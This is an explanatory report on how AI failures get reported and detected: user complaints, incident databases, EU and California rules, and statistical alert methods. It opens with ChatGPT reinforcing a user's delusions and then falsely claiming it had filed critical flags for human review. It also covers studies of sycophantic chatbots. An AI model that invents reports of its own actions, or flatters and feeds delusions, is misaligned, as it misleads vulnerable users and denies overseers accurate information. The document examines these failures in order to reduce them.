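In May 2025, ChatGPT drew Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, into delusions that lasted nearly a month. It led him to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence he could not die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and other government bodies.

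With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent Brooks.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he wanted OpenAI to fix the behaviour for other people, so he told ChatGPT that the matter needed to go to the company immediately. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for internal review and that OpenAI would take it seriously. When Brooks questioned this, ChatGPT insisted that it had manually triggered a critical flag, in addition to one that his distress had triggered automatically. A few hours later he asked for the status of his report. ChatGPT told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review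 as a "high-severity incident".

ChatGPT had made all of this up. It could not start a human review or tell whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described the delusions and their severe effect on his mental health, warned that others might not escape in time, and offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he got a personal reply about how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked support to send it to the safety or legal team. The second reply explained in general terms why chatbots make things up and advised him to press thumbs-down on incorrect or problematic answers. He sent more detail and files of excerpts, and again got a reply that did not address them.

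Brooks did almost everything a developer could ask of someone reporting a problem. He recognised the harm, described it precisely, supplied evidence and persisted through two channels. After several emails, he still had no sign that anyone able to change the product had read his report. Adler has some sympathy for the company, since it receives a huge number of questions and many support staff are not equipped to help people in crisis. That is a reason to train staff to recognise reports of serious harm and pass them on.

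The false confirmations were also harmful because a user who believes a report is already under review has no reason to look for the real form. Brooks was sceptical enough to keep going, but another user might have stopped at the first reassurance. Adler mentions a man who had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, and who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025.

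A chatbot must therefore never claim to have filed a report that it cannot file. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. In one such test, simulated users could ask the chatbot to report a conversation, push back as Brooks did, and request an update hours later, while the developer counts how often it invents an answer. The chatbot should admit that it cannot send the report and direct the user to the channel that can. A developer could also give the chatbot a working report function, which should issue a reference number from the company's system so that the user has proof of receipt that doesn't depend on the chatbot's word.

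### When people like what harms them

Brooks complained only after his delusion had ended, and Anthropic's ratings data suggest that this is typical. Conversations that could distort a user's grasp of reality had a high thumbs-up rate. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in conversations where the chatbot could replace the user's moral judgement with its own, or take over decisions and actions that depend on the user's values.

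The researchers then looked at the smaller group in which the harm seemed to have happened. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Ratings in these cases were well below average. Others had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of them still held the belief, and their ratings remained above average.

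The most likely explanation is that people rate a conversation lower when they notice the harm, and that some kinds of harm keep them from noticing. But the evidence is observational, so the researchers couldn't test how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user may have been praising a useful paragraph rather than the flattery around it.

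Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison as an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first tested 11 models on Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. On average, the models told these people they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

They then randomly assigned people to a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. In one study, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined themselves in it and read a single reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with the non-flattering version, the flattering one had these effects:

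| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again, which is the kind of preference a thumbs button records. The effects held across personality types and attitudes to AI, so they were not confined to people who were unusually easy to influence. However, the researchers measured intentions and did not check whether anyone later apologised. In the second study, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Random assignment does rule out the possibility that flattery happened to go to people who were already content.

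In April 2025, two kinds of user feedback on the same ChatGPT model conflicted. OpenAI tested several versions of an update on some of its users, who preferred one and came back to it more often, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought that version was too eager to flatter, but OpenAI released it on a Friday. ChatGPT's most vocal users immediately complained in public about absurd praise, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Each test user had judged only the answers they received, while people who posted their chats could compare them and see that everyone got the same praise. A later section covers how ratings had shaped the model in training.

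A developer could catch some of this by asking a sample of users after a week or a month whether the advice had helped, since a rating at the end of a chat comes too early to capture regret. A follow-up question would still miss people who continue to believe what the chatbot told them, so someone else has to notice the harm. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a Danish study that searched psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for mentions of chatbots. It found 38 cases of harm, such as strengthened delusions or mania, among fewer than 0.1% of the patients. Clinicians can only record chatbot use they hear about, so the true number is probably higher.

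## Where people can report an AI failure outside the company

After several unhelpful replies from OpenAI, Allan Brooks had little reason to write to its support team again. People in his position need somewhere else to report a failure, because a developer that ignores a report may be the only organisation that received it.

An outside channel also helps when a flaw affects more than one company. An attack that works on one AI system will probably work on others, as Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. A researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

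### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. In the table, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident.

| System | What people can report | Anonymous reports | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
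| Anthropic, security form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google, AI bug programme | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, security form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates software fixes | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
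| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | No | 15 | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | No | 6 | 13–19 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's bug programme | All three, in any system | No | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | All three, in any system | Yes | 7 | 19 |
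| AIAAIC, an independent repository | All three, in any system | No | 9 | 10 |
| OECD, proposed common format | All three, in any system | No | 7 | 29 |

Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation or embarrassment, but makes it harder for the recipient to ask follow-up questions.

The survey identified five design problems. The first is that people can't find the right channel or learn how it works. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which flaws to report through them, and ordinary users are unlikely to know more.

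The second problem is unclear scope. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three in its bug programme, and it sends complaints about content elsewhere. Each reporting system also has its own categories of harm, so analysts can't easily combine reports from different systems.

The third problem is choosing the questions. Recipients want details that help them reproduce a fault, while reporters want a short form. Longer forms don't always include the most useful questions. Recipients said they need to know whether a reporter has gone public or is about to, because that affects how fast they must act, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include that question.

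Fourth, the systems rarely exchange reports in a form that software can read, so reporters have to contact each organisation separately. Fifth, a person who saves an image of child sexual abuse as evidence, or attaches it to a report, may be committing a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gives reporters guidance about this.

### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source web form for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves real or synthetic child sexual abuse material.

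If the person answers yes to the question about abuse material, the form stops the report, does not accept the material, and directs them to the appropriate authorities. The answers to the other two questions determine whether the form treats the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The man with epilepsy would answer no to all three questions, so the form would treat his report as a hazard.

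The form has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. The remaining questions depend on earlier answers. For example, questions about attackers appear only if the reporter says an attacker could use the flaw. When the reporter selects a product, the form also shows the developer's usage policies to help the reporter identify which rule the AI's answer broke.

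Reporters with more time can fill in up to 30 fields, including the steps that reproduce the fault. One optional field, the session identifier, could be especially useful for chatbots because it helps the developer find the conversation in its logs.

FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the report, and the reporter chooses which of them should get it. The reporter can also download the report and send it independently. By default, the system keeps no copy on its servers, to avoid creating a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

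Most of this delivery network did not yet work at the system's release. The research paper describes automatic delivery to dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but Zhu and colleagues wrote on 1 July 2026 that the demo delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The people who tested early versions by filing real flaws were security researchers, so the tests are weak evidence of how an ordinary chatbot user would manage. Longpre and colleagues did not determine whether the system increases reporting or speeds up the response, and leave that for later work. Even if the network were complete, it would not oblige recipients to fix the reported flaws.

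### Databases that depend on the news

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures whose editors filter the submissions. But according to Longpre and colleagues, it collects incidents that have already appeared in the news media. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched its own public monitor of AI failures in 2023, but the monitor has no form for the public. Software searches the web for media reports of AI incidents and classifies them, as Wei and Heim (2025) describe in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

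Both collections are therefore likely to miss a failure unless it interests a journalist. The press covered the death of Bowen Wan, whose parents sued OpenAI. The man with epilepsy came to no harm, and newspapers would probably not write about his six-day schedule, even if thousands of other people had received one like it.

News coverage also distorts trends. The number of recorded incidents can rise because editors assign more reporters to AI, or because a lawsuit makes private events public. It can also level off while a harm spreads, since later deaths linked to chatbots get less coverage than the first. Like complaints on Reddit, these databases can show that a problem exists but not how often it happens.

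Aviation has much more complete records. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in the United States reached the regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed. Industry participates far less in AI incident databases. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, and Wei and Heim warn that such databases often lack the information engineers need to learn from a case.

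### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has one reporting channel for companies and another for the public. *Article 73* requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authority that supervises AI products in the country where the incident happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

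The company must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It must report no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company can send an incomplete report first and the details later.

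Article 73 doesn't specify whether a company is "aware" of an incident when a user has complained about it but no one at the company has read the complaint. It also requires the company to inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect an investigation into the cause. A developer that receives a report of serious harm would therefore be wise to preserve the model version involved before releasing a fix.

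No company has to report under Article 73 yet. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system did not. The Council of the European Union explained during negotiations that no system counts as high-risk until those rules take effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with certain listed uses, such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for the start of incident reporting. A system already on the market by the relevant date will generally fall under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

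The regulation will also redirect some of these reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The office will usually receive them if the same company makes both the model and the product, or if the product is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Both conditions apply to ChatGPT. However, a general chatbot is not automatically high-risk, so many harmful answers may fall outside Article 73.

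Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU AI Act classes as having systemic risk, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

*Article 85* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act to complain to the relevant authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article sets no deadline and does not promise the complainant a decision. The AI Office can use its investigative powers in response to such a complaint.

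This right has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers breaches of the Act, not all harmful answers. The man with epilepsy would probably struggle to name a provision now in force that his chatbot had broken. Someone whose photograph an app had turned into a realistic nude image would have a stronger case, because a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers general-purpose image tools if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must include correcting misuse that people report, so a provider that ignores user reports could be in breach.

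The right authority may be hard to find. The Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that only a few EU countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their official contact points for the Act.

As enacted in September 2025, California's SB 53 lets anyone report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, with no deadline for the public. Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, must report these incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

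The California definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers deaths and injuries from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control over a model, and some cases where a model deceives its own developer. It would not cover a seizure after bad medical advice or Brooks's delusions.

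Google Play's rule is much broader, although it is a condition of using an app store and not a law. Since early 2024, Google has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. The reports go to the app's developer and not to an outside body, but Google can remove an app that breaks the rule.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
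| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must, in practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | National authority or AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the cases above |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Model developers must | AI Office | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone may | Relevant authority | None |
| SB 53, developers | Frontier developers must | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent |
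| SB 53, public | Anyone may | California's Office of Emergency Services | None |
| Google Play | Users may; apps must offer the button | The app's developer | None |

### Who should run a channel

Many people use AI through a business that has built its own product on the developer's model. Suppose a pharmacy chain's assistant gives a customer the six-day schedule. The pharmacy may know which medications the customer takes and what instructions it gave the assistant. If it had told the assistant to keep answers short, that instruction might have made it leave out a warning, and the pharmacy could correct the instruction the same day. But the pharmacy can't retrain the model or check whether other companies' assistants give the same advice.

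| Who runs the channel | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations it stores, model versions, similar cases among its own users | The model and the software around it |
| Client | Its own customers, instructions and records | Its instructions and filters, or its choice of model |
| Independent organisation | Whatever reporters send, about any company's system | Nothing directly, but it can warn developers and the public |
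| Regulator | Reports, plus records it has the power to demand | It can order corrections, impose fines or restrict a product |

A developer is best placed to diagnose and fix a fault, but it also has the most to lose by admitting one. An independent organisation can notice when several companies' chatbots make the same mistake, though it usually has no access to their logs. A regulator may also be reluctant to invite reports because it worries that a large number of incidents will make it look bad, as Wei and Heim (2026) note in the conference version of their paper.

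American aviation separates the collection of safety reports from enforcement. Pilots and other staff can report problems to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that competition would make AI developers reluctant to join such a system.

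### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

Companies have a reason to keep quiet about serious failures, which is the main argument for requiring disclosure. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care.

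Companies can avoid a reporting duty if its wording leaves a loophole. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies might similarly evade an AI law that covered only harm "caused by" a chatbot by blaming the user's decision to follow its advice.

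Mandatory systems usually cover only serious harm, so they miss most warning signs. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused none. Nobody was hurt in the incident that the man with epilepsy complained about, so the authorities would hear about it only through a voluntary channel.

Regulators use mandatory reports partly to hold companies responsible, whereas voluntary systems work best when reporters don't fear punishment. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems for accountability and for learning. Like pilots, engineers at an AI company could expose their own mistakes by reporting. Chatbot users are usually reporting someone else's mistake, so they have less need of immunity. They are more likely to worry about privacy and, if they had asked for something forbidden, about losing their account.

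CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining three kinds of reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have their own easily accessible channel. All reports would go to bodies independent of the companies and would include a standard set of information. CSET bases this recommendation partly on American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

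CSET also proposes an independent agency, like the boards for transport accidents, to investigate the causes of significant incidents. Such an agency could follow up a report like Brooks's by examining the transcripts, the model version and the company's replies together. It would need legal access to the company's records, which neither FLARE-AI nor the public databases have.

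## How many reports become an incident alert

An agency can investigate an incident only after somebody notices it. A single flaw in a chatbot can produce harmful answers in hundreds of private conversations, but each person who complains knows only about their own. Somebody has to put the complaints together and decide when there are too many to be due to chance.

Dai and colleagues use the term "aggregated individual reporting" for a system in which people report their own experiences with one particular AI system, and the organisation in charge combines the reports over time and decides in advance what it will do if they show a certain pattern. In one of their hypothetical examples, OpenAI collects transcripts and comments from ChatGPT users. If these show widespread dangerous flattery, it restores the previous model and finds out why its tests missed the problem. In another, a hospital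 collects reports about software that writes up doctors' appointments. If the software keeps making mistakes about pregnancy complications, the hospital warns its maternity staff and tells the developer. As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

The American consumer-finance complaint database has only the first part, the individual reports, while VAERS, the vaccine system, has all three parts. Each VAERS report gives the vaccine's brand and batch, the side effect and some patient details. If a side effect appears more often than expected, the two health agencies that run VAERS investigate and notify the public.

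Outsiders can combine reports too, but they can't make the developer act. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, used a browser extension to collect YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything.

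Without a system for combining reports, a developer tends to notice whatever spreads on social media. The complaints about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 spread easily because nearly every user could produce a funny example. If a flaw affected only people who ask about seizure medicine, they would have much less to share.

### Grouping reports by meaning

Two users may report the same flaw as "this is dangerous" and "it told my mum to stop her tablets". Software can turn each report, together with the answer it concerns, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

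Anthropic's Clio then sorts the texts into groups with a method called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the software places that many centres among the texts. It assigns every text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. A model then writes a label for each group.

Dai and colleagues point out that Clio works on fixed batches of conversations, so it is unclear whether it can follow a trend. If a team regroups all its reports every week, the groups change, and the team can't compare this week's counts with last week's. The team could instead keep the group centres fixed, count the new reports closest to each centre, and have an analyst read any report that is far from all of them.

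According to Anthropic, Anthropic Insights, a tool that lets researchers study conversations with Claude, drops any group below a minimum number of conversations or accounts. The minimum helps protect privacy, but a warning system with the same rule could discard a group of six reports of a dangerous dose.

An analyst who notices six similar complaints, defines a group around them and then tests that group on the same six will nearly always find an excess, even if there has been no real increase. The team should define the group from old reports and test it on new ones.

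### Comparing a group with its baseline

A group's baseline is the number of reports it would normally receive. If a chatbot has 1,000,000 chats a day and a new flaw causes harm in one of every 100,000, the chatbot gives ten harmful answers a day. If users report 5% of them, the developer gets one extra report every two days on average.

If the developer normally receives 100 reports a day, the extra ones are invisible in the total. Daily totals vary by about ten either way by chance alone, and the excess would take almost ten years to stand out clearly. But if complaints about stopping medicine normally arrive at a rate of 0.1 a day, the developer would expect one in ten days and would now get about six:

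| What the developer counts over ten days | Normal number | Average with the flaw | Chance of at least that many without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 1,000 | 1,005 | 44% |
| Reports about stopping medicine | 1 | 6 | 0.06% |
| Half of those reports, if the software splits the group in two | 0.5 | 3 | 1.4% |

These chances come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen. Reports aren't independent when they come from linked accounts or from one angry person who files six, so the developer should count people rather than reports and discount groups that act together.

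If the developer watches 1,000 groups that each average one report in ten days, a 0.0006 chance per group means that about 0.6 groups will reach six reports by chance in any ten-day period, or about 22 false alarms a year. Waiting for eight reports reduces false alarms to roughly one every three years, but it also makes the alert less likely to catch the flaw. The flaw produces an average of six reports in ten days, so the count would reach six in about 55% of ten-day periods and eight in only 26%.

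The better threshold depends on what the developer does after an alert. Reading six conversations takes a doctor perhaps an hour, so 22 false alarms a year are a small burden compared with ten more harmful answers every day. Withdrawing a model affects every user, so it requires much stronger evidence. A developer could therefore set a low threshold for reading the conversations and a high one for taking the model down. If an alert comes after ten days, about 100 people will already have received a harmful answer.

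The baseline is an estimate. A hundred days of records at 0.1 reports a day contain only about ten reports, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.18 a day. At that rate, the chance of six or more reports in ten days is 1.1%, nearly 20 times what the developer calculated. The developer also has to scale the baseline with the number of chats, and estimate it again from new data when a designer moves the report button.

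### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug-safety analysts often don't know how many people have taken a medicine, so they can't calculate how often it causes a side effect. They compare reports with other reports instead. The proportional reporting ratio is

(reports of the problem on this product / all reports on this product) ÷ (reports of the problem on other products / all reports on other products)

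Suppose a developer has 2,000 reports on a new model, of which 40 mention medication advice, and 6,000 on older models, of which 30 do. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 4. Because the counts are small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 6.4, but even 2.5 is well above 1.

A ratio of 4 means that medication makes up four times as large a share of complaints about the new model as of complaints about the older ones. The new model may not give bad medication advice four times as often. For example, suppose the new model has handled 40 million chats and the older ones 30 million, and both draw one medication complaint per million chats. The ratio would still be 4 if total complaints fell from 200 per million chats to 50, perhaps because the new model is better at everything else. AI developers usually know how many chats each model has handled, so they should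 calculate both the ratio and the number of medication complaints per million chats.

Under-reporting can leave the ratio almost unchanged. If only one user in 20 reports a problem, regardless of the problem or the model, all four numbers shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays at 4. Even if people report a particular harm unusually rarely, the ratio is still about right as long as they under-report that harm equally on both models. Smaller counts do make the result less certain, and if nobody recognises the harm, there are no reports of it to compare.

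Publicity is more troublesome because it can raise the reporting rate for one complaint about one product. For example, after newspapers covered the lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death, some ChatGPT users may have rechecked what it had told them about their own medicines. If press coverage had doubled the medication reports on the new model from 20 to 40, the ratio would have been about 2 without the coverage, and publicity would account for half of the apparent problem.

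Publicity about one issue can hide a problem with another. If an outcry over flattery brought in 2,000 more complaints about the new model, medication's share would fall from 40 reports in 2,000 to 40 in 4,000. The ratio would drop from 4 to 2, although the medication advice had not changed. Analysts can leave the flattery complaints out of the total and recalculate.

Sorting reports by the date of the conversation instead of the date of the complaint can help distinguish a new flaw from a surge caused by news coverage. If a news story prompts people to report chats from months ago, complaints jump on the day of the story, but the dates of the chats are spread out. If a release introduces a flaw, most of the reported chats date from after that release. The method is imperfect because people remember recent chats better and may have deleted old ones.

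### Testing after every report

Each time a developer checks its report counts, random variation may trigger a false alarm, so daily checks raise the overall risk. The developer could wait until the end of a fixed period, but any real flaw would keep affecting users in the meantime. A sequential test sets thresholds that keep the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the developer checks.

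*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, designed to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others. The test compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. If a group accounts for 10% of users and 17.5% of reports, the ratio is 1.75. The analyst chooses a threshold, β, and the test raises an alarm once there is strong evidence that the true ratio exceeds β.

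One version works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 for each group and multiplies it after every report. With β times the group's share of users written as *q*, the multiplier is

1 + λ(1 − *q*) if the report comes from the group, and 1 − λ*q* if it does not

where λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the size of the bet. Software adjusts λ as reports come in, but the arithmetic is simpler if it stays at 1. For a group with 10% of users and β = 1.5, *q* is 0.15. Each report from the group then multiplies the stake by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85.

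If the group really sends 15% of reports, gains and losses cancel out on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 290 is at most one in 290. With 29 groups and a threshold of 290 for each, the chance of even one false alarm is at most 10%, however long the test runs. If the group sends 40% of reports, the stake typically passes 290 after about 38 reports. Watching 1,000 groups instead of 29 would raise the threshold to 10,000, but the stake would reach it after only about 62 reports.

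A false alarm here means only that the group does not file too many reports. To conclude that it suffers more harm, the analyst also needs to make an assumption about who reports. Dai and colleagues divide the number of reports a group files by the number of harms it suffers, and call the result its report-to-incidence ratio. They then assume that no group's ratio is more than *b* times the average. A group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its relative risk (how often it suffers harm compared with the average user) multiplied by its tendency to over-report. It follows that

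relative risk ≥ β / *b*

In their example, β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, so each group files at most 25% more reports per harm than average. Users in a group that sets off the alarm therefore suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user. If *b* were 1.75, the bound would fall to 1 and the alarm would not be evidence of extra harm. An AI developer can't determine *b* from the reports alone, but could estimate it by checking random samples of conversations from each group, if it had enough of them.

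### Vaccine and mortgage results

Dai and colleagues tried the test on reports to VAERS of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and fed in the reports in the order in which they had arrived in 2021. With β = 2, all three versions of the test raised the alarm about young men first:

| Version of the test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
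|---|---|---|
| Count with an approximate threshold | 34 reports, 22 February | 256 reports, 10 May |
| Betting | 61 reports, 23 March | 241 reports, 8 May |
| Count with a strict threshold | 69 reports, 28 March | 530 reports, 30 May |

The numbers count myocarditis reports from everyone, not only from the group in question. The alarm about boys came later at least partly because children aged 12 to 15 could not get the vaccine until May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk, which the test might have found sooner and with less data. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. Doctors' case reports might have prompted the same search in early 2021, but a team watching every possible side effect would have needed a higher threshold.

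Setting β = 2 also means assuming that no group files false reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports. Publicity could make that assumption false, for instance if news about young men led doctors to report doubtful cases in them but not in older women. As a stricter check, the researchers raised β to 3, and the betting version still flagged young men after 80 reports, on 5 April.

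The mortgage experiment was harder. It used 2019 applications to three large American lenders, where the harm was a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. The applicants fell into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Nobody had filed complaints, so the researchers simulated them. In one simulation, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. In another every rejected applicant did, and in a third those in the worst financial position complained most. The betting version gave these averages over 100 random orders of the reports:

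| Who complains | β = 1.2: reports before the alarm | True relative risk | β = 1.8: reports before the alarm | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Every rejected applicant | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The relative risk is for the first group to set off the alarm, so the test found groups that did fare worse. With a higher β, the test found groups that were more severely harmed but took far longer. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it, which the method allows without more false alarms.

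An alarm can pick out a group that complains a lot but has hardly been treated worse than anyone else. This happened in the simulation where applicants with poor finances complained most. The version with the approximate threshold and β = 1.6 raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports, and the group it picked had a relative risk of only 1.05. One group in that simulation filed 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average, so the bound β / *b* was about 0.6, which is too low to guarantee that a flagged group has an elevated risk.

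The test also takes longer to flag a small group than a large one that suffers equally, and it requires the developer to know what share of its users belongs to each group. Chatbot companies often don't know their users' race or age, but they can record the app version, model and server behind every answer. The same comparison works for those, and it could have helped Anthropic in the summer of 2025.

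### Three faults in Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which McAllister wrote for the company, traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model. Together with the company's incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), it gives this timeline:

| Date | What happened |
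|---|---|
| 5 August | A fault begins to send about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers |
| Early August | The first complaints arrive and look like the normal variation in feedback |
| 25–26 August | Two more faults appear |
| Late August | Complaints become more frequent and persistent, and Anthropic starts to investigate |
| 29 August | A routine change to how traffic is spread across servers makes the first fault far more common, and complaints jump |
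| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2–4 September | Engineers put the first fixes in place |
| 9 September | Anthropic announces that it has resolved two faults and is still investigating |
| 12 September | Anthropic announces that it has found the causes of the reported problems |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes its explanation |

The first fix came about four weeks after the first complaints, and Anthropic took more than another week to find all the causes. By late August, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some speculated that the company was secretly limiting the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load.

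The complaints were hard to interpret partly because users' experiences differed so much. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests tended to go there too, so one person could get a string of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so most customers there would have had no reason to complain.

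The other two faults produced different symptoms. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code. The other, in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes discarded the most likely next word. It appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, and the same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. An engineer trying to reproduce a complaint could easily have concluded that the user was mistaken.

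Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations, and the company had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to that day's change.

The fault that inserted foreign characters lasted eight days, from 25 August to 2 September, while the misrouting lasted 30 days. The first fault probably ended sooner because its symptom was easy to recognise and describe. Reports of Thai letters in an English answer are easy to group together, and there are normally almost none. However, misrouting affected few requests for most of August, so the difference may partly reflect how many people encountered each fault.

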